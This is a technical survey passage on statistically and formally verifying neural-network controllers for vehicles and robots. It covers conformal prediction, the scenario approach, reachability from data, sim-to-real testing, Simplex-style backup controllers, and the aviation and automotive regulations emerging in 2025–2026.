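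Another way to assess the safety of one particular drive is to use its recorded data. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, by Ghosh and André, considers logs with noisy and missing records. Their tool, Posto, simulates random trajectories and keeps those that pass through every record in the log. If a kept trajectory is unsafe, Posto returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise it continues until a Bayesian test is satisfied. With a uniform prior, the test needs 1,145 safe trajectories to reach odds of 100,000 to 1 that at least 99 percent of the matching trajectories are safe. Posto handled three case studies, one of them with a neural controller, in under 250 seconds each. The method is slower with more precise logs because fewer random trajectories match them.

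### The calibration set in hand

The 90 percent guarantee averages over the calibration runs as well as the new run. An engineer usually calibrates only once, and that set of 99 runs may contain unusually small errors. If the scores have a continuous distribution, about 46 percent of calibration sets give a tube that contains fewer than 90 percent of new runs. Most of these tubes fall short by only a few percentage points, but the engineer can't tell whether their tube is one of them.

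Using a higher-ranked score fixes this. With the 95th score instead of the 90th, only 2.5 percent of calibration sets give a tube that contains fewer than 90 percent of new runs. The engineer can then claim, with more than 95 percent confidence, that this particular tube contains a new run with probability at least 0.9. Researchers call such two-level statements "probably approximately correct", or PAC. If the engineer uses the highest score, the calculation becomes the zero-failure rule from the section on statistical model checking.

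Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, compared the ordinary and higher ranks on a linear system with five variables. They aimed for 95 percent coverage and repeated the calibration 1,000 times with 100 new runs each. The ordinary rank fell short in 44.2 percent of the repetitions and the higher rank in 3.7 percent. The higher rank increased the final set's volume by 27 percent with 100 calibration runs, but by only 3 percent with 5,000.

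### Surrogates and temporal logic

For a requirement in signal temporal logic, the robustness of a run can serve as the score. If the tenth-lowest robustness in 99 runs of the cruise controller is 14 metres, a new run will keep at least 14 metres more than the required gap with probability at least 90 percent. This bound doesn't require a surrogate.

A surrogate, such as a small network that predicts the robustness from the starting state, can help the engineer find risky starting states. The score is the amount by which the surrogate overestimates the robustness. Suppose the 90th of the 99 scores is 0.8 metres, and bound propagation proves that the prediction is at least 15 metres for every permitted starting state. The actual robustness of a new run is then at least 14.2 metres with probability at least 90 percent. This guarantee is statistical because the scores come from a sample of runs,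 even though the proof about the surrogate covers every permitted starting state. If the prediction were below 0.8 metres in some region, the engineer would know to look for failures there.

The same reasoning applies to reachable sets. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Hashemi and colleagues that computes these sets from learned surrogates, and *pacSTL* (2025) derives bounds for temporal-logic requirements from reachable sets estimated from data.

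### Designs fitted to samples

A control engineer may want the best controller that works for every value of an uncertain quantity, such as a vehicle's mass. Each value adds a constraint, so there are infinitely many, and the exact problem is usually intractable. In the scenario approach, which Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) explain in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, the engineer samples N values at random and solves the problem with only those N constraints. Let d be the number of quantities that the optimizer can adjust. If the problem is convex and

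N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

then, with confidence 1 − β, the solution violates a newly sampled constraint with probability at most ε.

For ε = 0.01, β = one in a million and d = 10, the right-hand side is 200 × (13.8155 + 10) = 4,763.1, so 4,764 samples are enough. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra samples because β appears inside a logarithm. Lowering β to one in a trillion raises the number to 7,527, while halving ε instead doubles it to 9,527.

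In one of Campi and colleagues' examples, a controller must suppress noise in a system with four uncertain parameters. The optimizer adjusts two controller gains and an upper limit on the output variance, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives a sample size of 5,206 systems. The resulting controller keeps the variance at or below 1.16 for at least 99 percent of systems. A controller tuned to the nominal parameters removes the noise completely at those values, but lets the variance exceed 1.16 at some others.

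The number of adjustable quantities matters because a flexible design can fit its sample closely and still fail on new samples. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, illustrate this with 1,650 random points in a plane and the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. Three points determine the strip, and removing any other point leaves it unchanged. With 99.999 percent confidence, the strip contains at least 99 percent of the distribution the points came from.

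In any convex problem, at most d samples determine the solution in this way. Campi and Garatti use this to prove a sharper condition: N samples are enough if the probability of fewer than d failures in N trials, each failing with probability ε, is at most β. For ε = 0.01, β = 0.00001 and d = 10, this condition requires 2,942 samples, compared with 4,303 under the simpler formula. With d = 1, it reduces to the zero-failure rule.

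This theorem cannot be used to train a neural controller because it assumes convexity. The benchmark's cruise network has about 1,800 weights, and its behaviour is not a convex function of them. Even if the theorem applied, the simple formula would require roughly 367,000 samples for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. It is easier to leave the trained network unchanged and fit a set to the states that the closed loop reaches.

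### Reachable sets from data

A reachable set fitted to samples should contain a new state with high probability, whereas the proved sets in earlier sections contain every reachable state. If the set is nonconvex, an extension of the scenario approach first fits it and then counts the samples whose removal would change it, which requires solving the optimization problem again for each sample.

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, recommend something simpler. They fit the set to some of the samples, count how many of the rest fall outside it, and apply the exact binomial bound. Both methods had 3,000 samples in total and a permitted error probability of one in a billion:

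| System | Method | Upper bound on the probability of a miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, 2 variables | Scenario | 0.035 | 22 minutes |
| Oscillator, 2 variables | Holdout | 0.018 | 10–15 seconds |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | Scenario | 0.051 | 5.5 hours |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | Holdout | 0.019 | 35–50 seconds |

The holdout figures are for the best of several ways to divide the samples. Neither system had a neural controller, but the method needs only samples. The fitted set may itself be a neural network. For instance, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) reports scaling to more variables than grid-based and polynomial methods can handle.

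Enlarging such a set until it certainly contains every reachable state is much harder. Dietrich and colleagues argue that the number of samples must then grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that the method also needs assumptions about the dynamics, such as a limit on how fast nearby trajectories can separate.

Conformal prediction and the scenario approach coincide when the shape of the set is fixed and only its size can change. Both then sort the samples by how far out they lie, discard the outermost few and draw the boundary through the next one. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) proves this for matched parameters. It also warns against counting the samples outside the set and then choosing α to match that count, an error it identifies in a 2024 paper on reachable sets represented by neural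 networks. A valid correction has to allow for every possible count. With 1,500 test samples, the correction raised the average bound from the holdout figure of 0.0226 to 0.0280.

They recommend the holdout method or the scenario approach because conformal prediction needs more data. In their example, it took 72,347 samples to guarantee 95 percent coverage with an error probability of one in a billion. But they kept the ordinary rank and required the coverage to be within half a percentage point of 95 percent. With the higher-rank method that Huang and colleagues use, 405 samples are enough, although the set may be larger than necessary.

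### Many requirements from one sample

Engineers sometimes simulate first and then look for requirements that every trace satisfied. The zero-failure rule doesn't apply to a requirement chosen using the same data that is used to test it. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, a thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, solves this by covering a whole class of requirements at once. With a large enough sample, there is a high probability that every requirement in the class with no violations in the sample has a violation probability below ε.

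The sample size depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of requirements, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of traces such that, for every subset, some requirement in the class holds for the traces in that subset and fails for the rest.

The class of requirements that put an upper limit on the peak of each of five signals has a VC dimension of 5. For ε = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, Blohm's formula gives a sample size of about 15,800 traces, which is enough for every combination of the five limits. This class is simple enough for the scenario approach, which needs only 1,600 traces to certify the tightest limits that fit the sample, and therefore any looser limits. The VC method is more useful for requirements with an "or" or with adjustable time intervals, where there may be no single tightest choice. Blohm derives bounds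 on the VC dimension for STL formulas with adjustable numbers, assuming that the signals are sufficiently well behaved.

The required sample size grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for estimating every violation rate to within ε. But the method gives no information about a requirement if even one sampled trace violates it.

### When the distribution changes

All these guarantees assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the sample. Lindemann and colleagues describe versions of conformal prediction that tolerate a bounded change in distribution. The change can be measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If this distance is at most 0.05, a tube that contains 95 percent of runs before the change contains at least 90 percent afterwards. To guarantee 90 percent after the change with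 99 calibration runs, the engineer therefore takes the 95th score instead of the 90th.

The tolerance is small in practical terms. If the lead car's starting position in the cruise benchmark is uniformly distributed, shifting its 20-metre range by one metre produces a distance of 0.05. If the permitted distance is 0.1, a 90 percent guarantee would require a tube that contains every run before the change, and no finite number of calibration runs can establish that.

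If the engineer knows how the starting distribution has changed, weighting the calibration runs can correct for the change, much as in importance sampling. Adaptive conformal prediction needs no assumption about the distributions. It widens the region after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so that the long-run proportion of misses approaches α. Because this guarantee covers only the long-run average, it is of little help when a single miss can cause a crash.

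Huang and colleagues look for a score that hardly changes when the controller does. They fit a linear model to recorded runs and calibrate its prediction errors, given the commands that the controller actually issued. To build the tube, they propagate all permitted starting states and commands through the model as zonotopes and add the calibrated error at each step. They compared this with two methods that calibrate the states directly. The table shows the percentage of new runs that stayed inside each tube, with a target of 95:

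| Change after calibration | Calibrated prediction errors | Calibrated distance to the predicted set | Calibrated box around observed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts only at the corners of the permitted set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Feedback controller replaces random commands | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner start and a constant extreme command | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

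The first method's final set has about six times the volume of the others. Its tolerance to change also depends on the accuracy of the linear model. A proof requires a known bound on the model's error, and Huang and colleagues leave the problem of calculating that bound from data for future work.

The method works with any controller whose commands stay within the permitted range, but none of the tested controllers was a neural network. Because the tube covers every sequence of permitted commands, it does not depend on how the controller responds to the state. For the cruise benchmark, the tube would include runs in which the ego car keeps accelerating towards the braking lead car, so it could not be used to prove the requirement unless the permitted commands excluded such acceleration.

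## Cameras, simulators and the physical system

The guarantees in the earlier sections apply to a set of equations or a simulator. How far they apply to a real machine depends on easily overlooked details, such as how the model treats time.

### The treatment of time

In the single-pendulum benchmark of the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, a network sets a motor's torque every 0.05 seconds to raise a leaning pendulum. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright and may be falling further at up to 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The controller meets this requirement under sample-and-hold but not if the network acts continuously. In the continuous simulation by Sasaki and colleagues, the pendulum that started with the largest angle and speed was still more than 1 radian from upright after 0.5 seconds.

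Sample-and-hold may help here because the held command is always slightly out of date. As the pendulum rises, the motor still applies the torque chosen when the pendulum leaned further, which was probably a stronger push. Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control as a second benchmark where continuous feedback can change the outcome, but their text describes immrax's result there as verified while their table lists it as falsified.

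CLIPPER and the tools compared with it used a third model of time, in which the plant moves in Euler steps. An Euler step multiplies the current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the state, as if the rate stayed constant during the step. Akinwande and colleagues sampled starting states and found that the pendulum fails under this model too. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the pendulum starts at 1.175 radians and 0.2 radians per second, and the motor pulls it back with a constant acceleration of 2.2 radians per second squared. After half a second, it is at exactly 1 radian. Ten Euler steps covering the same half second put it at 1.03 radians, because each step uses the speed from the beginning of the step.

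Two versions of TORA, the cart steadied by a rotating weight, also pass in continuous time and fail with Euler steps. Here the numerical method causes the failures. The cart oscillates on a spring, and each 0.5-second Euler step enlarges the oscillation by a factor of √1.25, or about 12 percent, so ten steps triple it. The weight can change the cart's speed by at most 0.05 per step, which is too little to compensate. No controller could bring the cart to its target in this model, so the failures are not evidence against the networks.

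The same calculation raises a doubt about the third version of TORA, in which the cart's position must stay between −2 and 2. Akinwande and colleagues give a step of 1 second and list proofs by five tools. But with the printed equations and step, the position is below −2.3 after three steps from every permitted starting state, whatever the network outputs. The tools presumably used a smaller step.

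Of these models, sample-and-hold with a continuous plant is the closest to a digital controller, but it usually assumes that a command takes effect the instant the reading is taken, while a real computer needs time to evaluate the network. If such small changes to the model reverse a verdict, as they do for the pendulum, the requirement holds with very little margin.

### Generated images

The benchmark networks take positions and speeds as input, whereas a network that drives by camera takes pixels. No equation gives the pixels of a road scene from the car's position, so a verifier cannot calculate which inputs the network may receive.

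One substitute for the missing equation is a generative model, a second neural network that produces images like those from the camera. It takes the physical state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, that account for differences between images taken from the same state. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that maps states to commands, which closed-loop tools can analyse. Katz and colleagues used this approach for a taxiing aircraft that steers by camera.

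Cai, Fan and Bak applied it in 2025 to an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues describe the system's state as the distance, from 0 to 60, and the speed, from 0 to 30. The generator receives the distance and four latent variables, which lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and can change at every control step, 20 times a second.

Cai and colleagues divided the states into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations from each. They found collisions from 3,463 cells. For the rest, they chained several control steps into one large network and bounded its output with alpha-beta-CROWN. They proved no cells safe with one step, 384 with two and 2,669 with three, the most steps they could handle. After 374 hours of computation on graphics processors, 3,868 cells remained undecided.

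CLIPPER settled 1,116 of the undecided cells, 1,105 of them without analyzing the images or the network. The controller can brake but cannot accelerate, and drag always slows the car a little. In those 1,105 cells, the car would stop in time without braking, so it is safe whatever the network does. The other 11 required an analysis of the network, and 2,752 cells are still undecided. Verification through a generated camera image is therefore possible, but far from routine even with two state variables and one obstacle.

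Such a proof also does not show that the generator can produce every image the camera might deliver. The generator may never produce images with low sun, a dirty lens or an unusually shaped obstacle, and the narrow range of the latent variables probably allows only slight variation. Comparing generated images with real ones can reveal large differences, but neural networks sometimes react strongly to differences that people can hardly see.

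### Bounds on perception error

The other substitute leaves images out of the proof. Suppose one network estimates the gap to the car ahead from an image, and a separate controller uses the estimate. One can then assume that the estimate is within, say, 1 metre of the true gap, and treat the error as a disturbance. The crosswind car example in the section on barrier certificates used the same kind of assumption, a position error of at most 0.25.

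The bound has to come from measurements, which makes the guarantee statistical. Suppose an engineer tests 2,995 independent images and finds no error above 1 metre. The engineer can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of images have errors above that bound. But the cruise controller would use 50 images in a 5-second run, so up to 5 percent of runs could include an error above the bound. To limit this to 0.1 percent of runs, the engineer would need about 150,000 independent images. Testing 2,995 complete runs takes about the same number of images and is better, because consecutive images resemble each other and don't count as independent tests.

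The measurements apply only to the roads, weather and lighting in which the engineer took them. They also depend on the controller, because a controller that follows more closely or swerves more often gives the camera different views, so a bound measured with a human driver may not hold when the network controls the vehicle.

### From simulator to hardware

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, took statistically verified networks from simulation to real machines. They used a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables, and a quadrotor with twelve. The procedure was:

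1. Use a linear model to calculate a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller provably works.
2. Train a network on starting states sampled from this region.
3. Test the network on new samples until statistical model checking shows, with 99 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent of runs break a safety limit or score below a promised level. If any run fails, add it to the training set, train again and restart the test.
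4. Enlarge the region along one axis and repeat, until it cannot grow along any axis.

Under the zero-failure rule, a successful test requires 459 runs without a failure. However, the 99 percent confidence applies to a single test, and Curcio and colleagues describe no correction for the repeated retraining and retesting.

The final regions had 6.14 times their original volume for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's region grew more mostly because it has more variables, since both regions grew by about 57 percent per variable on average. Networks trained with four versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm all failed the statistical test, breaking a safety limit in 3 to 20 percent of the cart's runs and 5 to 54 percent of the quadrotor's.

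Curcio and colleagues then ran the verified networks on hardware, with and without a powerful fan blowing at the machine. They had trained one version of each network with random errors in its sensor readings and commands. The table shows how many seconds the real cart took to settle. Each run lasted 20 seconds, so a value of 20 means the cart settled at the end or not at all.

| Starting distance from target (metres) | Fan | Linear controller | Network | Network trained with noise |
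|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | off | 19.1 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | off | 20 | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.28 | off | 19.3 | 18.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | on | 18.4 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | on | 19.4 | 19.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.28 | on | 2.4 | 20 | 1.2 |

Both networks had passed the same kind of test in simulation, but the one trained with noise settled about ten times as fast. The linear controller had a mathematical proof, but the proof covered a linear model without wind, and the controller could not complete the quadrotor's course with the fan on.

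The first-round networks are a clearer warning. They too had passed the statistical test for the small initial region, but the cart network trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole. Neither quadrotor network completed its course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, and the one trained with noise crashed. A failure rate below 1 percent in one simulator did not hold even in another simulator.

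Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving a network to hardware. That may be right, but the networks from the final round had also trained for longer and on harder cases, which could explain their success equally well. There were also few hardware tests. If each of the six settings in the table was run once, six successes show only that the failure rate is below 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. No network that failed the statistical test ran on hardware, so the study can't show how well the test separates good networks from bad ones.

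### Measuring the mismatch

A guarantee about the physical system requires measuring how much it differs from the simulator. One way is to start both from the same state and record the largest difference between them. Suppose an engineer makes 299 real drives with the cruise controller, and the gap never differs from the simulated one by more than 3 metres. Then, with 95 percent confidence, the difference exceeds 3 metres in fewer than 1 percent of drives. If the simulated car keeps at least 3 metres more than the required gap in 99.9 percent of runs, then, with the same confidence, the real car violates the requirement in at most 1.1 percent of drives.

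Nearly all of that 1.1 percent comes from the small number of real drives, so more simulation would barely reduce it. Reducing the part due to the mismatch to 0.1 percent would take 2,995 real drives, and that many drives without a violation would establish a failure rate below 0.1 percent without any simulation.

Engineers can also widen the model. They add a disturbance to the plant's equations, enlarge its bounds until the model can reproduce every recorded trace, and then verify the controller again. The calibrated prediction errors of Huang and colleagues are a statistical version of this method. The widened model can be used to verify several controllers, provided they keep the machine in conditions like those in the recordings. But summer recordings don't show how the brakes will perform on ice, and wider bounds make the proof harder.

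Curcio and colleagues used neither method, and they name a tighter link between statistical verification and real-world guarantees as future work.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can check some assumptions while the machine is running. After each reading, a monitor uses the model to calculate which states are possible at the next reading. If that reading lies outside this set by more than the sensor error, some assumption is false, such as the strength of the brakes or the limit on the wind.

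A second safeguard, known as the Simplex architecture, adds a simple verified controller that can take over from the network. Let R be a set of safe states such that the backup controller, starting anywhere in R, keeps the machine in R forever. A barrier certificate or a theorem prover can establish this. At each reading, the switch calculates every state the machine could enter before the next reading if it followed the network's command. It passes the command on only if

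- all of these states are safe, and
- every state possible at the next reading is in R.

Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. If the machine starts in R, it is in R again at every later reading, so it stays safe whatever the network outputs. The monitor that Prebet and colleagues added to their highway network works this way, with full braking as the backup.

The condition has to account for the cars' future motion, because a switch that waits until the gap is unsafe acts too late. In the control-envelope example, both cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The lead car may brake at once and stop within 90 metres. If the network accelerates the ego car at 2 metres per second squared for the next 0.1 seconds, the car covers 3.0 metres and then needs 91.2 metres to stop. The switch can therefore allow the command only if the gap is more than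 4.2 metres.

Sensor errors increase this distance. If each speed reading may be off by 0.5 metres per second and the gap reading by 1 metre, the measured gap has to exceed 11.3 metres. Errors in the model can increase it even more. With exact sensors but brakes that slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the ego car needs a gap of more than 27 metres. A monitor would detect the weak brakes only once the car brakes, which may be too late. The backup controller relies on the same brakes, so its proof no longer holds and the network is no longer protected. The verified model therefore has to include the weakest brakes the car may have.

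The switch should also preferably measure the gap with a separate sensor, such as radar. If it uses the same camera network as the controller, one perception error can affect both. Some machines also have no equivalent of full braking. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup controller is harder to design and verify.

Such protection may be less common in practice than engineers expect. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) compares 31 traditional controllers with 31 that contain learned or fuzzy-logic components. Blocks that enforce explicit limits are largely absent from the second group, although the 13 practitioners surveyed expected to find them. In one example, a conventional motor controller has blocks that cap the current, while the version with a learned policy replaces the whole control law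 with a single block. The models came from research, competitions and a software company's examples, so they may not represent commercial products. The AI-enabled controllers also rely heavily on custom code, which could contain limits that a count of standard blocks would miss.

### What regulators accept as evidence

Specific European aviation rules for learned components are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published draft specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on new technical guidance. Its earlier guidance covered systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The new draft adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention, as well as reinforcement learning, which is used to train many neural controllers.

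In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the evidence it expects from developers. They have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it performs its function safely and reliably within them. The evidence includes robustness tests, validation in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and a link to the aircraft's overall safety assessment. Developers also have to record how they collected, selected and labelled the training data, because EASA considers a model's behaviour inseparable from its data. A proof about the finished network would cover only part of this evidence. After approval, operators have to watch for declining performance and for changes in the data the system receives.

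EASA also maintains that AI cannot lower safety expectations, which suggests that the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours will stay. Its position on software tools is that a tool should be qualified, to a level that matches the risk, if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without checking it fully and independently. This principle would seem to apply to a reachability tool whose "verified" result replaces other tests.

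In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace explored formal proofs as evidence, using formal methods to help check a neural network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour against some of EASA's objectives. The network estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. It does not control an aircraft, so the project did not have to analyse a closed loop. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that regulators set objectives but offer no guidelines on which tools and methods to use. A developer who wants credit for a barrier certificate or a statistical test would therefore have to agree on this with EASA case by case.

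Rules for cars have advanced further. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared validation method. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system can drive safely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal as requiring evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and requiring the manufacturer to keep monitoring and reporting after the cars are in use.

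According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and this later monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. A manufacturer could therefore include a reachability proof or a simulated failure rate in its safety case, but would have to justify the model it was based on. Draft guidance from May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes frameworks for judging whether a simulation is credible.
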